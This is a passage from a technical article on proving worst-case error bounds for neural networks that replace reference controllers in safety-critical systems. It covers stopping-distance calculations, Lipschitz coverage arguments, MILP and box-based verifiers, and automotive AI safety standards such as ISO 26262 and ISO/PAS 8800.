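Under ISO 26262, a proved bound is evidence that the network meets its requirement. In a SOTIF analysis, it removes the need to search for inputs where the network copies the reference badly, because engineers can assume that the error is always 0.2 m/s² in the worse direction. They must still look for situations in which the reference itself brakes too late. For example, if the optimisation routine assumes a dry road, the network inherits that assumption and may brake too late on a wet one.

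A developer could abuse this by copying the proved bound, say 0.5 m/s², into the requirement, so that what would have been a fault becomes permitted behaviour. The tolerance should therefore come from the hazard analysis, before anyone knows how well the network performs.

### From an error bound to a stopping distance

At constant deceleration a, a car travelling at speed v stops in a distance of

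d = v² / (2a).

From 30 m/s, or 108 km/h, with the reference command of 6 m/s², the distance is 900/12 = 75 m. If the network falls short by ε = 0.2 m/s² throughout the stop, it is

d = v² / (2(a − ε)) = 900/11.6 ≈ 77.6 m.

The error therefore adds about 2.6 m to the stopping distance. A car that began braking exactly 75 m from the queue would hit it at about 5.5 m/s, or 20 km/h. The safety requirement can prevent this by specifying that the car start braking at least 77.6 m away. Engineers could also derive the limit on ε from the distance available. If they can allow only 2 m for the network's error, the deceleration must be at least 450/77 ≈ 5.845 m/s², so ε may be no more than about 0.155.

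The same ε has very different effects elsewhere in the operating domain. In a stop from 15 m/s at 6 m/s², the 0.2 m/s² shortfall adds only 0.65 m to the stopping distance. In a gentle stop from 30 m/s at 2 m/s², it adds 25 m, because the error is a tenth of the commanded deceleration. A single ε for all of X may therefore be stricter than necessary for hard braking and too loose for gentle braking. The team could divide X into regions and prove a separate bound for each.

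The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The reference is right to command 6 m/s², and the speed and distance readings are accurate. The bound compares two controllers that receive the same readings, so it says nothing about a faulty sensor.
- The car achieves the deceleration that the network commands. This takes a friction coefficient of about 0.6, which a wet road might not provide.
- Braking starts immediately. A delay of 0.1 seconds adds 3 m, more than the network's error does.
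- The road is level. A 2 per cent downhill slope takes away about 0.2 m/s² if nothing compensates for it, as much as the network might.
- The command stays constant, and the error is at its worst from beginning to end.

The last assumption is usually pessimistic, because a real controller recalculates its command many times a second and would probably brake harder as the gap closed. Claiming credit for that would require a closed-loop analysis.

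The bound also limits how much harder the network can brake than the reference. If the network brakes at 6.2 m/s², the car stops in 72.6 m, which matters to a lorry following it. When the reference commands no braking, the network might still slow the car at 0.2 m/s², which passengers would barely feel. The proof therefore also helps with the hazard of unwanted braking, but only for errors caused by the network's approximation.

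Fink, Adiego and colleagues, in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, distinguish static properties, which relate a network's output to its input at one moment, from temporal properties, which concern a system's behaviour over time. The error bound is static, while "never hit the queue" is temporal. They also describe how three specialists share the work of specifying a property. A functional safety engineer writes the high-level requirement, a control engineer turns it into a concrete specification, and a formal methods expert encodes that as a property a tool can check. In the braking example, the control engineer would calculate the stopping distance. The process may take several rounds, because the specialists use different vocabularies and the first version often fails to express what the safety engineer meant.

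### What the AI standards add

Fink and colleagues say that this workflow comes from three documents on AI: ISO/PAS 8800, ISO/IEC 24029 and ISO/IEC TR 5469. They report that all three recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. This is encouraging for a developer who has proved an error bound, but ISO/IEC 24029 is about robustness, not how closely a network matches a reference.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a publicly available specification, a type of document that ISO can issue before a full international standard is ready. It describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. It focuses on machine learning but does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail, so it is unlikely to contain acceptance criteria for ε.

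The scope of ISO (2024) does allow for approximation error, since it lists output insufficiencies of AI elements separately from systematic errors and random hardware errors. An error within the permitted 0.2 m/s² might count as an output insufficiency if it contributes to a hazard, even though the network meets its requirement. The braking team could then address it in one safety argument without first deciding whether it falls under ISO 26262 or ISO 21448.

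Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026) picks out three additions to ISO 26262:

- **Operating conditions.** Developers must define where the AI element can operate safely and show that the vehicle enforces those limits while driving. X could form part of the definition, with an input check like the one for the tailplane network.
- **Data.** The quality and origin of training data become part of the safety argument. This is easier when a reference controller generates the examples.
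- **Safety performance.** Developers need evidence of safe behaviour across a representative range of real conditions. An error bound cannot provide it, since X doesn't specify how often each condition occurs.

The article concludes that ISO/PAS 8800 moves certification towards empirical validation and away from deterministic proof. That is probably right for a network that recognises pedestrians, but less convincing for the braking network, where a proof can settle the accuracy question and road tests can concentrate on the reference, the sensors and the brakes. The article also claims that machine learning breaks ISO 26262's assumption of deterministic behaviour, but a network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same input, at least on the same hardware and software. It does lack a structure that engineers can use to predict how it will fail.

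ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, covers functional safety and AI in all industries and sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can handle Class I with existing functional safety standards. For Class II those standards are not enough, but developers can identify further properties and methods that would close the gap. For Class III, nobody can yet identify such methods. A small network with a reference function probably fits Class II, with proving a worst-case error bound as one of the additional methods. A large camera network is much harder to place there.

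TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains information but no requirements. ISO and IEC are developing a successor, TS 22440, as a technical specification, which can contain requirements. They registered Part 2 of TS 22440, which gives guidance, as a project in May 2024.

### The third edition of ISO 26262

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still in force. ISO reviewed and confirmed *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018) in 2024, and work on revising it began that October, according to DIN's *Road vehicles*. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) lists artificial intelligence among the topics for the new edition and gives 2027 as the expected publication year.

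That date has probably slipped. Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* (2026) put the formal draft international standard in the last quarter of 2027 and publication in the second quarter of 2028. But BSI's *AUE/32/1*, which lists the projects a British standards committee follows, shows Parts 7, 8 and 9 open for public comment from 14 October 2026. BSI is also taking comments on Parts 3 and 12 until 7 December. National bodies usually consult the public on the formal draft, so the work may be about a year ahead of Omnex's timetable.

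Omnex counted about 300 comments on Part 6 of the first draft, more than on any other part. The consultancy also listed validation of machine learning among the gaps the committees still had to address. It expects the next edition of ISO 21448 even later, with a formal draft at the end of 2028. HORIBA MIRA's *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025) raises the question of how to keep all these documents aligned when those on AI change so quickly.

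ISO has started to turn ISO/PAS 8800 into a series of full standards. It registered ISO 8800-1, which will define the vocabulary, on 7 October 2026. Part 2 will set general requirements for any AI technology, and ISO plans later parts that refine them for specific methods such as machine learning. Those later parts would be the natural place for a rule on when a proved error bound may replace tests.

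## How can samples be turned into a bound on every input?

The tailplane and braking examples assumed a proved ε. One way to get it starts with a test developers already do, in which they run the network and the reference function on many inputs and record the largest difference. If every input in X is close to one they tried, and neither function can change much over a short distance, the error on any other input can't be much larger.

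### The coverage argument

A function f has Lipschitz constant L_f if moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than L_f × d. For a function of one input, L_f limits the steepness of the graph. L_N is the network's Lipschitz constant, and ε_D is the largest error at any sample. The coverage radius δ is the largest distance from any point of X to its nearest sample.

Take any input x and call its nearest sample s. The error at x splits into three parts:

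f(x) − N(x) = [f(x) − f(s)] + [f(s) − N(s)] + [N(s) − N(x)].

Since x and s are at most δ apart, the change in f between them is at most L_f δ and the change in N is at most L_N δ. The middle bracket is the error at a sample, which is at most ε_D. The size of a sum never exceeds the sum of the sizes, so

‖f(x) − N(x)‖ ≤ ε_D + (L_f + L_N)δ.

This holds for every x in X, so the right-hand side is a worst-case error bound.

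Suppose the output of the cooling-valve table from the first section changes by at most 3 percentage points per degree, and its network's output by at most 4. If a developer compares the two every 0.1 °C, every temperature is within δ = 0.05 °C of a tested one. If the largest error at the tested temperatures is 0.1 points, the error anywhere is at most 0.1 + (3 + 4) × 0.05 = 0.45 points.

The same calculation covers the 0.1 °C strip where the error climbed to 40 points, which could fit between two samples. To climb from 0.1 to 40 points within 0.05 °C, the error must change by about 800 points per degree, so L_f + L_N must be at least that large. The network's steepness therefore raises the bound to 40 points or more, which allows for such a strip even though the developer never finds it.

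The samples only have to leave no gap wider than δ allows. They don't have to be random or typical of real use, and the developer may reuse the training data.

### A patent from 1999

The idea is older than most work on neural network verification. Radoslaw Zakrzewski described it for aircraft fuel gauging, where a network would replace a large lookup table that gives the quantity of fuel in a tank. Zakrzewski's patent, *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, belonged to Simmonds Precision Products. The European Patent Office's record (2003) dates the US application to 16 December 1999, the US patent (number 6473746) to 29 October 2002 and the European patent to 20 August 2003.

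The method divides the table's input range into small rectangular cells and compares the network with the table at every corner. A program calculates the network's Lipschitz constant from its weights. It can also calculate the table's slopes exactly, because the stored entries and the interpolation rule determine them. Every quantity in the argument is therefore known, apart from rounding. If the bound is too loose, the developer reruns the program with smaller cells.

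Zakrzewski also improved on the basic inequality, which assumes that the gap between f and N grows at the maximum possible rate away from every sample. A well-trained network usually has nearly the same slope as the table, so the gap grows more slowly than that. His sharper bound for a cell is the average error at its corners, plus an allowance for how fast the error is growing there and another for how much that rate could change inside the cell. The first allowance is small when the slopes match, and the second shrinks with the square of the cell size.

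Zakrzewski argued that if a table can be certified, a network whose error is proved to be small enough should be certifiable too. This is reasonable for accuracy, but DO-178C has other requirements as well. The patent also covers networks that estimate fuel mass from noisy sensors. Their error bound is relative to a computer model of the tank and its sensors, and Zakrzewski accepted that this model might also need to be certified.

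A later companion paper, *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy* (Zakrzewski, 2001), presented the method for networks that replace large tables. Another, *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications* (Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski, 2002), extended it to networks built from polynomials and reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was then qualifying a software tool based on these methods.

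### The reactor, worked through

A developer can also use the inequality in reverse, choosing ε first and then working out how densely to sample. Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks*, rearranged it as

δ = (ε − ε_D) / (L_f + L_N).

For the reactor, Alsmeier and colleagues chose ε = 0.05 moles per litre and designed the MPC law to tolerate command errors of that size. They allowed an error of 0.01 at the samples, estimated L_f as 3.1531 and limited L_N to 3.5. That gives δ = 0.04/6.6531, or about 0.0060.

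The reactor's state has four concentrations, each between 0.05 and 0.45, so the full range is a four-dimensional box with sides of 0.4. In a regular grid with samples at the cell corners, the point farthest from any sample is the centre of a cell. In four dimensions, that distance equals the grid spacing, so a spacing of 0.0060 is enough. The whole box would need about 20 million points, but the team kept only the 6,417,883 in the region where it estimated the MPC law can hold the reactor within its limits. At 20.73 milliseconds per solution, computing the commands for all of them would take about 37 hours on one processor thread.

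The team used the network's structure to bound its Lipschitz constant, L_N. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants and applies a nonlinear step. The constants cancel when one output is subtracted from another. The matrix stretches the difference between two inputs by at most the matrix's norm, and the nonlinear step stretches it by at most the step's steepest slope. Multiplying these factors across all the layers gives an upper bound on L_N. This bound is usually higher than L_N itself, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most.

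Whenever an update raises the product above the limit of 3.5, the training program shrinks all the weight matrices by the same factor to bring the product back to 3.5. For example, if an update raises the product to 4.2, the program multiplies each of the four matrices by (3.5/4.2)^(1/4), about 0.955. The finished network's product was 3.4999, so the limit probably constrained the training.

Without such a limit, the bound can become too wide to be useful. In *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025) trained a network to approximate 10 cos(x) with and without a similar constraint on its layers. Accuracy was almost the same, but the average width of the error bound was about 10 with the constraint and about 2,400 without it.

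The reactor bound is far from tight. ε is 58 times the largest error in the closed-loop runs, 0.00086. Most of the difference comes from the allowance for gaps between samples, (L_f + L_N)δ, which is 0.04. Replacing the 0.01 allowed at the samples with the measured 0.00138 lowers the bound only to 0.041. A flatter network would not lower it much either, because a network that follows f closely must be nearly as steep as f.

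Sampling more densely helps, but it takes far more computation. Proving ε = 0.005 with the same network would need a coverage radius 11 times smaller, and so about 15,000 times as many samples. Solving the MPC problem for all of them would take about 60 years on one thread.

Even in two dimensions, the drone example needed 1,231,052 samples. Its MPC law is much steeper, with an estimated L_f of about 20. The allowed error at the samples was 2 newtons out of an ε of 3, and the remaining 1 newton gave δ = 1/(20 + 25), or 0.022.

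### How the cost grows with dimension

For a given δ, the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. The table below keeps the reactor's δ of 0.0060 and its box with sides of 0.4, and changes only the number of dimensions. The times for MPC are based on 20.73 milliseconds per solution throughout, although larger problems usually take longer. The times for a lookup table are based on 20 million comparisons a second, the speed Zakrzewski (2004) used for his own estimates in *Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets*.

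| Inputs | Samples for the full box | Time if f is the MPC law | Time if f is a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,200 | 46 seconds | under a millisecond |
| 4 | 20 million | 5 days | 1 second |
| 6 | 3 × 10¹¹ | 190 years | 4 hours |
| 8 | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 4 million years | 10 years |

These times are for one thread, and the work divides easily among many. With 10,000 threads, the six-input MPC case would take about a week, but the eight-input case would still take 400 years.

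The method therefore suits tables better than optimisation routines, because tables are much faster to evaluate, but even with tables it can handle only a few more inputs. Zakrzewski calculated that even a coarse grid with 20 intervals per input needs 4.08 million points for five inputs, which is easy, and 1.67 × 10¹³ for ten, which would take just under ten days. Twenty inputs would take over 400 billion years. In *Randomized approach to verification of neural networks* (2004) he turned to random sampling. The computation this requires doesn't depend on the number of inputs, but it gives only a probability that the network is accurate.

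A developer can save some samples by dividing X into regions and finding a separate Lipschitz constant for each, so that only the steep regions need a fine grid. Zakrzewski did this for individual cells, and Alsmeier and colleagues list it as future work. The number of samples needed still grows exponentially.

### Which steps are proved?

The reactor's ε of 0.05 combines proved steps with estimated ones:

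| Ingredient | How the team obtained it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Error at the samples, below 0.01 | Compared the network with the MPC law at all 6.4 million | Checked, up to the solver's accuracy |
| L_N = 3.5 | Multiplied the layer norms | Proved, apart from rounding |
| δ = 0.0060 | Laid a regular grid | Follows from geometry, but the edge of the region is an estimate |
| L_f = 3.1531 | Measured slopes at 10,000 points | Estimated |
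| A sample in the same smooth region as each input | None | Assumed |
| The inequality | Derived it as above | Proved, if everything else holds |

One weakness is that the estimate of L_f may be too low. At each of the 10,000 points, the team changed the state by 0.0001 in both directions and measured how much the command changed. In four dimensions, 10,000 points are only about ten per axis, so a small steep region could easily lie between them. The team used the reactor estimate, 3.1531, without adding a margin.

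Training reduced the measured error at the samples to 0.00138, so the bound of 0.05 would still hold for a true L_f of up to 4.59, about 45 per cent above the estimate. If the true value were twice the estimate, the inequality would guarantee only a bound of 0.060. The team could test its estimate with little extra work by comparing the commands at neighbouring training samples. A slope above 3.1531 would show that the estimate was too low, but finding none would not prove it right.

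Ataei and colleagues tested the effect of understating the Lipschitz constant, again using 10 cos(x) but with noise in the data. They calculated error bounds from different fractions of the estimated constant. With the full value, 1.5 per cent of test points fell outside the bound, which they attribute to the noise. With half the value it was 6.6 per cent, and with a tenth it was 44.5 per cent. The network's typical error hardly changed, so an engineer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the problem. The smaller constants also gave narrower bounds, which might look better despite being less reliable.

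The condition about smooth regions is subtler because an MPC law consists of pieces, each with its own set of limits that the planned motion reaches. Within a piece, the command changes smoothly with the state. Where two pieces meet, the law may have a kink, at which its slope changes abruptly but the command does not. If L_f is at least as large as the steepest slope on either side, the command still changes by no more than L_f times the distance along a straight line from x to the sample, provided that the line stays inside X.

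If the control law jumps between a sample and x, the sample gives no useful limit on the command at x, however small δ is. For example, a controller steering around an obstacle might command a left turn on one side of a boundary and a right turn on the other. No continuous network can copy such a law closely anyway, because near a jump of size J its error must come arbitrarily close to J/2 or exceed it.

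Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that coverage alone does not guarantee a sample in the right region, since the regions can have any shape. They leave the developer to choose a finer spacing by trial. Their closed-loop theorem allows for states exactly on a boundary, because random disturbances make the chance of landing on one zero. But a state just beside a boundary may have all its nearby samples on the other side, so the theorem assumes that a suitable sample exists for each such state. The researchers take the absence of violations in 16,000 evaluations as support for their conditions. It is some support, but it comes from the kind of sampled testing that the bound was meant to improve on.

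### Finding a rigorous L_f

For a lookup table, a program can read the steepest slope from the entries. For MPC, the difficulty depends on the type of problem.

If the system's equations and limits are linear and the objective is quadratic, the MPC law is continuous and made of flat pieces. On each piece, the command is a fixed matrix, the gain, times the state, plus a constant. L_f is the largest norm among these gains. A program can list all the pieces and take the maximum, but there may be far too many to list. A problem with 10 decision variables and 40 constraints has up to 1.2 billion combinations of active constraints.

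Fabiani and Goulart avoid listing the pieces by writing the search for the largest gain as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. A solver then finds the exact maximum. The method measures size by adding up entries or taking the largest one. The reactor calculation uses ordinary straight-line distance, so the result has to be converted, which gives a looser bound.

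Li, Liu and You (2026), in *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs*, proved that no method can quickly approximate L_f to within about 3 per cent on every such problem, unless the computer science conjecture P ≠ NP is false. The problem stays hard when the controller has a single input. If the number of constraints or decision variables is fixed, computing time grows only polynomially.

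However, the result concerns the hardest cases, and a particular small controller may be easy. A proof also needs only an upper limit on L_f, which can be loose. For instance, if a developer used twice the reactor's estimated L_f, the number of samples would rise about fivefold, which is feasible in four dimensions.

The reactor's MPC problem is nonlinear, so none of these methods applies directly. Alsmeier and colleagues (2025) assumed that the law has a Lipschitz constant because they could not guarantee one for nonlinear MPC in general. A solver can calculate the exact slope at one state by differentiating the conditions that an optimal solution satisfies, and they used slopes calculated this way to train networks that match the law's slopes as well as its commands. But slopes at separate states are still only samples. A proof would have to limit the slope over whole regions and rule out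 jumps between them.

A developer could avoid the problem by replacing the reference function with a table of MPC commands and a rule for interpolating between them, and making that table the requirement. L_f would then be exact, and Zakrzewski's method would apply in full. But the table would differ from the MPC law between its entries, so any safety argument that relies on the law itself would need a separate bound on that difference.

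### Bounds that grow with distance

The coverage inequality applies the worst gap between samples, δ, to every input, even one right next to a sample. Replacing δ with the distance from x to its nearest sample gives a bound that is small near the data and grows away from it. Ataei and colleagues call such bounds distance-aware. In their simplest version, f and N have the same Lipschitz constant L, and the error is at most 2L times the distance to the nearest sample, plus the largest possible measurement noise.

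These bounds are meant for functions known only from data, such as an aircraft model based on wind-tunnel measurements. A controller could use them while running, for instance by staying farther from other vehicles when the input to its model of their motion is far from any data.

To get tighter bounds, Ataei and colleagues built a network called K-DAREK. It passes each input through a small conventional network with a limited Lipschitz constant, then through splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces. A classical formula bounds how much a polynomial can differ from a function between the points where the two are equal. K-DAREK adds terms to this bound for its error at those points and for errors from the earlier layers.

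The guarantee rests on strong assumptions:

- **The Lipschitz constant is known.** In practice, Ataei and colleagues estimate it from the training data, which creates the same weakness as in the reactor study.
- **The function is very smooth.** For the cubic splines they use, the formula needs four continuous derivatives. An interpolated table or a linear MPC law has kinks, so it doesn't qualify.
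- **The function divides into two stages like the network's.** They split its Lipschitz constant equally between the stages and acknowledge that other divisions are possible.

In tests on six real datasets, using two inputs from each, the two-layer version of K-DAREK had no errors outside its bounds. That is encouraging, but a very wide bound can also contain every error. When the same version learned cos(x) from 1,000 samples, its predictions were extremely accurate and no test points violated the bound, but the bound's average width was 2.07, which is wider than the full range of cos(x), from −1 to 1.

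## How can a computer search the whole input range?

The coverage argument relies on checks at isolated inputs and uses Lipschitz constants to bound the error between them. A computer can also search whole regions of inputs at once for a counterexample, using methods that cannot miss one.

### The exact maximum for a linear MPC law

For a linear MPC law, a solver can find the exact largest error rather than an upper limit on it. Such a law consists of flat pieces, and so does a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The difference between the two therefore also consists of flat pieces, and Fabiani and Goulart find its maximum with a mixed-integer linear program, the same kind of problem that gives L_f for such a law.

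The ReLU, y = max(0, z), is the only part of the network that isn't linear. If z always lies between −2 and 3, four linear constraints and a variable b that can only be 0 or 1 describe it exactly:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ 3b,  y ≤ z + 2(1 − b).

When b = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y = z, and the first then rules out negative z. When b = 0, the first and third force y = 0, and the second rules out positive z. A program has to find the limits −2 and 3 in advance, which it can easily do by passing the range of inputs through the earlier layers. A neuron whose z never changes sign needs no b.

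The MPC law can also be encoded without listing its pieces. Its optimal plan satisfies a known set of conditions, which are linear except for the requirement that each limit on the plan is either reached exactly or has no influence on it. An additional 0-or-1 variable for each limit encodes this choice. The solver then maximises N(x) − f(x) over every x in X, and a second run maximises f(x) − N(x).

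With 100 neurons and 40 limits, there could be 140 such variables and about 10⁴² combinations. Solvers avoid checking nearly all of them by using branch and bound. They first let every b take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an easy linear problem whose answer is at least as large as the true maximum. Then they fix one variable at 0 in one branch and at 1 in another, solve both, and discard any branch whose upper bound is below an error they have already found. A developer can also stop early. If the largest error found so far is 0.27 and the overall upper bound has fallen to 0.30, then 0.30 is already a valid ε.

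This is how Fabiani and Goulart found their worst-case error of 0.283. They then use this error in conditions for closed-loop stability. They also cite a proof that a large enough ReLU network can reproduce such an MPC law exactly, so the error comes from the network's training or size, not from using ReLUs.

### Replacing a curve with a line

If f is curved, a mixed-integer linear program cannot represent it exactly. Mathiesen and colleagues replace it with straight lines, one small region at a time:

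1. Divide X into boxes and take one of them, with centre c.
2. Replace f by its tangent at c plus a remainder, which is a range proved to contain the difference between f and the tangent everywhere in the box.
3. Ask a network verifier for an input in the box at which the network could be ε or more away from f, given only the tangent and the remainder.
4. If the verifier proves that there is no such input, the bound holds throughout the box.
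5. If it returns one, calculate f and N there. An actual error above ε is a genuine counterexample. Otherwise the remainder caused a false alarm, so cut the box in two and start again with each half.

If the remainder is wider than ε, the program cuts the box without calling the verifier.

One of their test systems is a water tank with a constant inflow and an outflow that depends on the depth x. The level changes at the rate f(x) = 1.5 − √x, and X runs from 0.1 to 10. At x = 4 the rate is −0.5 and the slope is −1/(2√4) = −0.25, so the tangent is

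t(x) = −0.5 − 0.25(x − 4).

In the box of radius r = 0.5 around 4, from 3.5 to 4.5, f differs from its tangent at 4 by at most ½Mr², by Taylor's theorem, where M is the largest second derivative in the box. The second derivative is 1/(4x^1.5), which peaks at 0.038 when x = 3.5, so the remainder is at most ½ × 0.038 × 0.25, or about 0.0048. This f always curves upward, so the tangent never lies above it and the gap is largest at an end of the box. That narrows the remainder to between 0 and 0.0042.

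For the larger of two networks, Mathiesen and colleagues set ε = 0.007. In this box the verifier must show that N(x) stays between t(x) − 0.0028 and t(x) + 0.007. Any network whose error there is below 0.0028 will pass. An error between 0.0028 and 0.007 is also acceptable, but it may cause a false alarm and a cut. Halving the box's radius reduces the remainder to roughly a quarter, so the false alarms soon stop unless the error is very close to ε.

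Near x = 0.1 the function bends much more sharply. A box from 0.1 to 1.1 would have a remainder of 0.136, about 19 times ε. For a remainder of 0.0042, the first box can have a radius of at most 0.038, 13 times smaller than the one around 4. If the boxes grow as the curve flattens, 14 of them cover X, compared with about 130 boxes of equal size. The coverage argument with the same allowance would need about 3,700 evenly spaced samples, assuming that the network is as steep as f. These counts somewhat understate the work the boxes require, since each sample needs one evaluation and each box needs a search.

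The saving grows with the number of inputs. Making the allowance ten times smaller requires samples ten times closer together in every direction but boxes only √10 times narrower, because the remainder scales with r². With four inputs, that means 10,000 times as many samples but only 100 times as many boxes.

Mathiesen and colleagues reduce the number of boxes further by treating each output separately and prioritising cuts along the inputs that make that output curve. In their model of a jet engine, for example, one output is 3x − y. A plane describes it exactly, so it needs no cuts to reduce the remainder. The method also works for functions that have no Lipschitz constant, such as √x between 0 and 1, which is infinitely steep at zero, because the tangent at the centre of a box still has a finite slope and the remainder is also finite.

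### What the method needs to know about f

For each box, the algorithm needs one linear function that is never above f and one that is never below it. A tangent with a remainder can supply both. So can a Lipschitz constant, because f differs from its value at the centre by at most L_f times the radius. The Lipschitz bounds are constant across the box, so they are looser than the tangent bounds, and using them amounts to repeating the coverage argument.

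A lookup table suits the method well. If a table has one input and interpolates linearly, f is exactly a line within each cell, so the remainder is zero. With more inputs, the usual interpolation rule multiplies inputs together, so f curves slightly, but a program can calculate the remainder from the table's entries. A tailplane table with 20 intervals for each of its three inputs would have 8,000 cells to check, or somewhat more after cuts.

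The reactor is harder, because its MPC law has no formula to differentiate. Proving linear bounds on that law over whole boxes is much the same problem as finding a rigorous L_f.

### Run times

Earlier work on such bounds mostly used satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which look for values that make a logical formula true or prove that none exist. Mathiesen and colleagues compared their program with the previous leading method, which uses dReal, an SMT solver that handles curved functions directly, without boxes and tangents. The larger networks in the table have three layers of 64 neurons, or roughly 9,000 weights. Times are in seconds, with a limit of one hour.

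| System | Inputs | Network | Boxes and tangents | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1 | 12 neurons | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Water tank | 1 | 3 × 64 | 0.56 | 459 |
| Jet engine | 2 | 10 and 16 neurons | 4.35 | 27 |
| Jet engine | 2 | 3 × 64 | 19 | over an hour |
| Steam governor | 3 | 12 neurons | 0.18 | 39 |
| Steam governor | 3 | 3 × 64 | 69 | over an hour |
| Spacecraft | 7 | 3 × 64 | 95 | over an hour |

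Their program proved the bound for all ten of the larger networks tested, while dReal finished only two, both with a single curved input. The program processed the boxes in parallel on eight processor cores, which could explain at most an eightfold speedup, but dReal took about 820 times as long on the larger water-tank network.

The spacecraft result is the most impressive because the proof took only a minute and a half for a system with seven inputs, which is too many to cover with a fine grid of samples. It is also the hardest to interpret, because the paper's list of settings gives no ε for this system, and a large ε can make a proof very quick.

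Another advantage of the box algorithm is that a failed proof gives a list of every box in which the bound holds, as well as a counterexample. dReal returns only a counterexample. When Mathiesen and colleagues checked a network that predicts trajectories, it failed in places but was certified on 99.03 per cent of the domain. A developer could use the list to keep the original controller wherever the bound was not proved.

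Researchers still use SMT solvers for similar proofs. Mathiesen and colleagues cite *Certified Approximate Reachability* (2025), by Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues. In that paper, the network learns a reachable set (the states a system can get into), and the proof bounds the error in that set.

### Bound propagation

The verifier in these experiments, Marabou, extends a standard algorithm for linear problems. Many other verifiers use bound propagation, which avoids most of the searching.

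The simplest version passes intervals through the network. For example, the two-neuron network N(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|, so its output lies between 0 and 1 when x is between −1 and 1. Each neuron's output also lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives a range of 0 to 2 for the sum. The upper limit is too high because interval arithmetic doesn't account for both neurons depending on the same x, which prevents them from both outputting 1.

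CROWN, a widely used method, keeps x in the calculation by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. On this interval, ReLU(x) is never above (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. Adding these two upper bounds cancels x and gives an upper limit of exactly 1. In a deeper network, CROWN works backward from the output, substituting such lines layer by layer until only the inputs are left. This gives two linear functions of the inputs that bound the network's output from below and above everywhere in the box.

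The limits are usually not exact, because the lines around each ReLU also enclose values that the network never produces. Cutting the box into smaller boxes can tighten the limits. In the example, even plain intervals give the right answer once x is known to be positive or negative.

### A network as the reference function

The function f can also be a neural network. A ReLU network has no second derivative at its kinks, so the Taylor remainder can't be used, but CROWN supplies the two enclosing linear functions that the box algorithm needs.

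Mathiesen and colleagues tried this on the Lorenz system, three equations with chaotic behaviour. They trained a network with 4,205,571 parameters to predict the state 0.02 time units ahead, then trained a second network, with 66,947 parameters, to copy the first. With ε = 0.6, proving that the small network matches the large one took 89 hours and 13 minutes on a desktop processor. The program went through 3,504,327 boxes, about 11 a second.

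Whether an ε of 0.6 is useful depends on what the network is for. It is one per cent of each coordinate's 60-unit range, but the state can change by less than that in one step of 0.02 time units. The Lorenz equations have a resting point near (8.5, 8.5, 27), where the state doesn't move, and close to it, a prediction that repeated the current state would also be right to within 0.6. The bound is more informative where the state moves further. At (−30, 30, 30), the first coordinate moves by about 11 units in one step, so 0.6 is roughly 5 per cent of the movement.

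An error of 0.6 per step is too large for longer predictions. One time unit takes fifty steps, and fifty such errors could add up to 30, half the range, even if the system didn't amplify them, as chaotic systems do. A controller that measures the state at every step might still be able to treat 0.6 as a disturbance, but it would also have to allow for the large network's own error relative to the Lorenz equations, which the proof doesn't cover.

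The experiment is more convincing as a demonstration of scale. The reference function has four million parameters and no usefully readable formula, which makes it about as hard to work with as a reference can be, yet the method still produced a proof. Eighty-nine hours is acceptable for a network that will fly unchanged for years, but less so for one that the developer retrains every week.

### Complete and incomplete verifiers

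A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Bound propagation alone is sound but incomplete, because it returns "unknown" when its limits are too loose. For certification, a proof from a sound incomplete verifier is worth as much as one from a complete verifier. The difference matters only when the proof fails, because a developer who gets "unknown" can't tell whether to retrain the network or buy more computing time.

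Branch and bound turns bound propagation into a complete method for ReLU networks. The program either cuts the input box or picks one neuron and treats the cases of positive and negative z separately. Once the sign of every z is fixed, the network is linear and its limits can be computed exactly. The box algorithm for curved functions is also nearly complete. If the true maximum error is below ε, repeated cutting eventually makes the remainders small enough for a proof, but if it equals ε exactly, the cutting might never end. A developer who wants the smallest possible ε therefore needs more boxes.

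Probably no method will be fast on every network, because the problem is NP-complete, and no known method solves NP-complete problems quickly in all cases. A benchmark in the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, turns logic puzzles into networks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). It uses building blocks from the paper on Reluplex, an early verifier for the ACAS Xu networks. Each puzzle asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses. A puzzle with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs and c + 2v hidden neurons. One output can reach 1, with the other at or below zero, only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also solve every such puzzle quickly, which computer scientists widely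 believe to be impossible.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and trained networks may be much easier to verify. The difficulty also depends on how a network's weights are arranged. Another benchmark in the competition makes verification harder by rewriting existing networks so that more neurons can change sign but the outputs stay the same. A developer choosing between two equally accurate networks should therefore prefer the one with fewer neurons that can change sign.

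### How large a network can verifiers handle?

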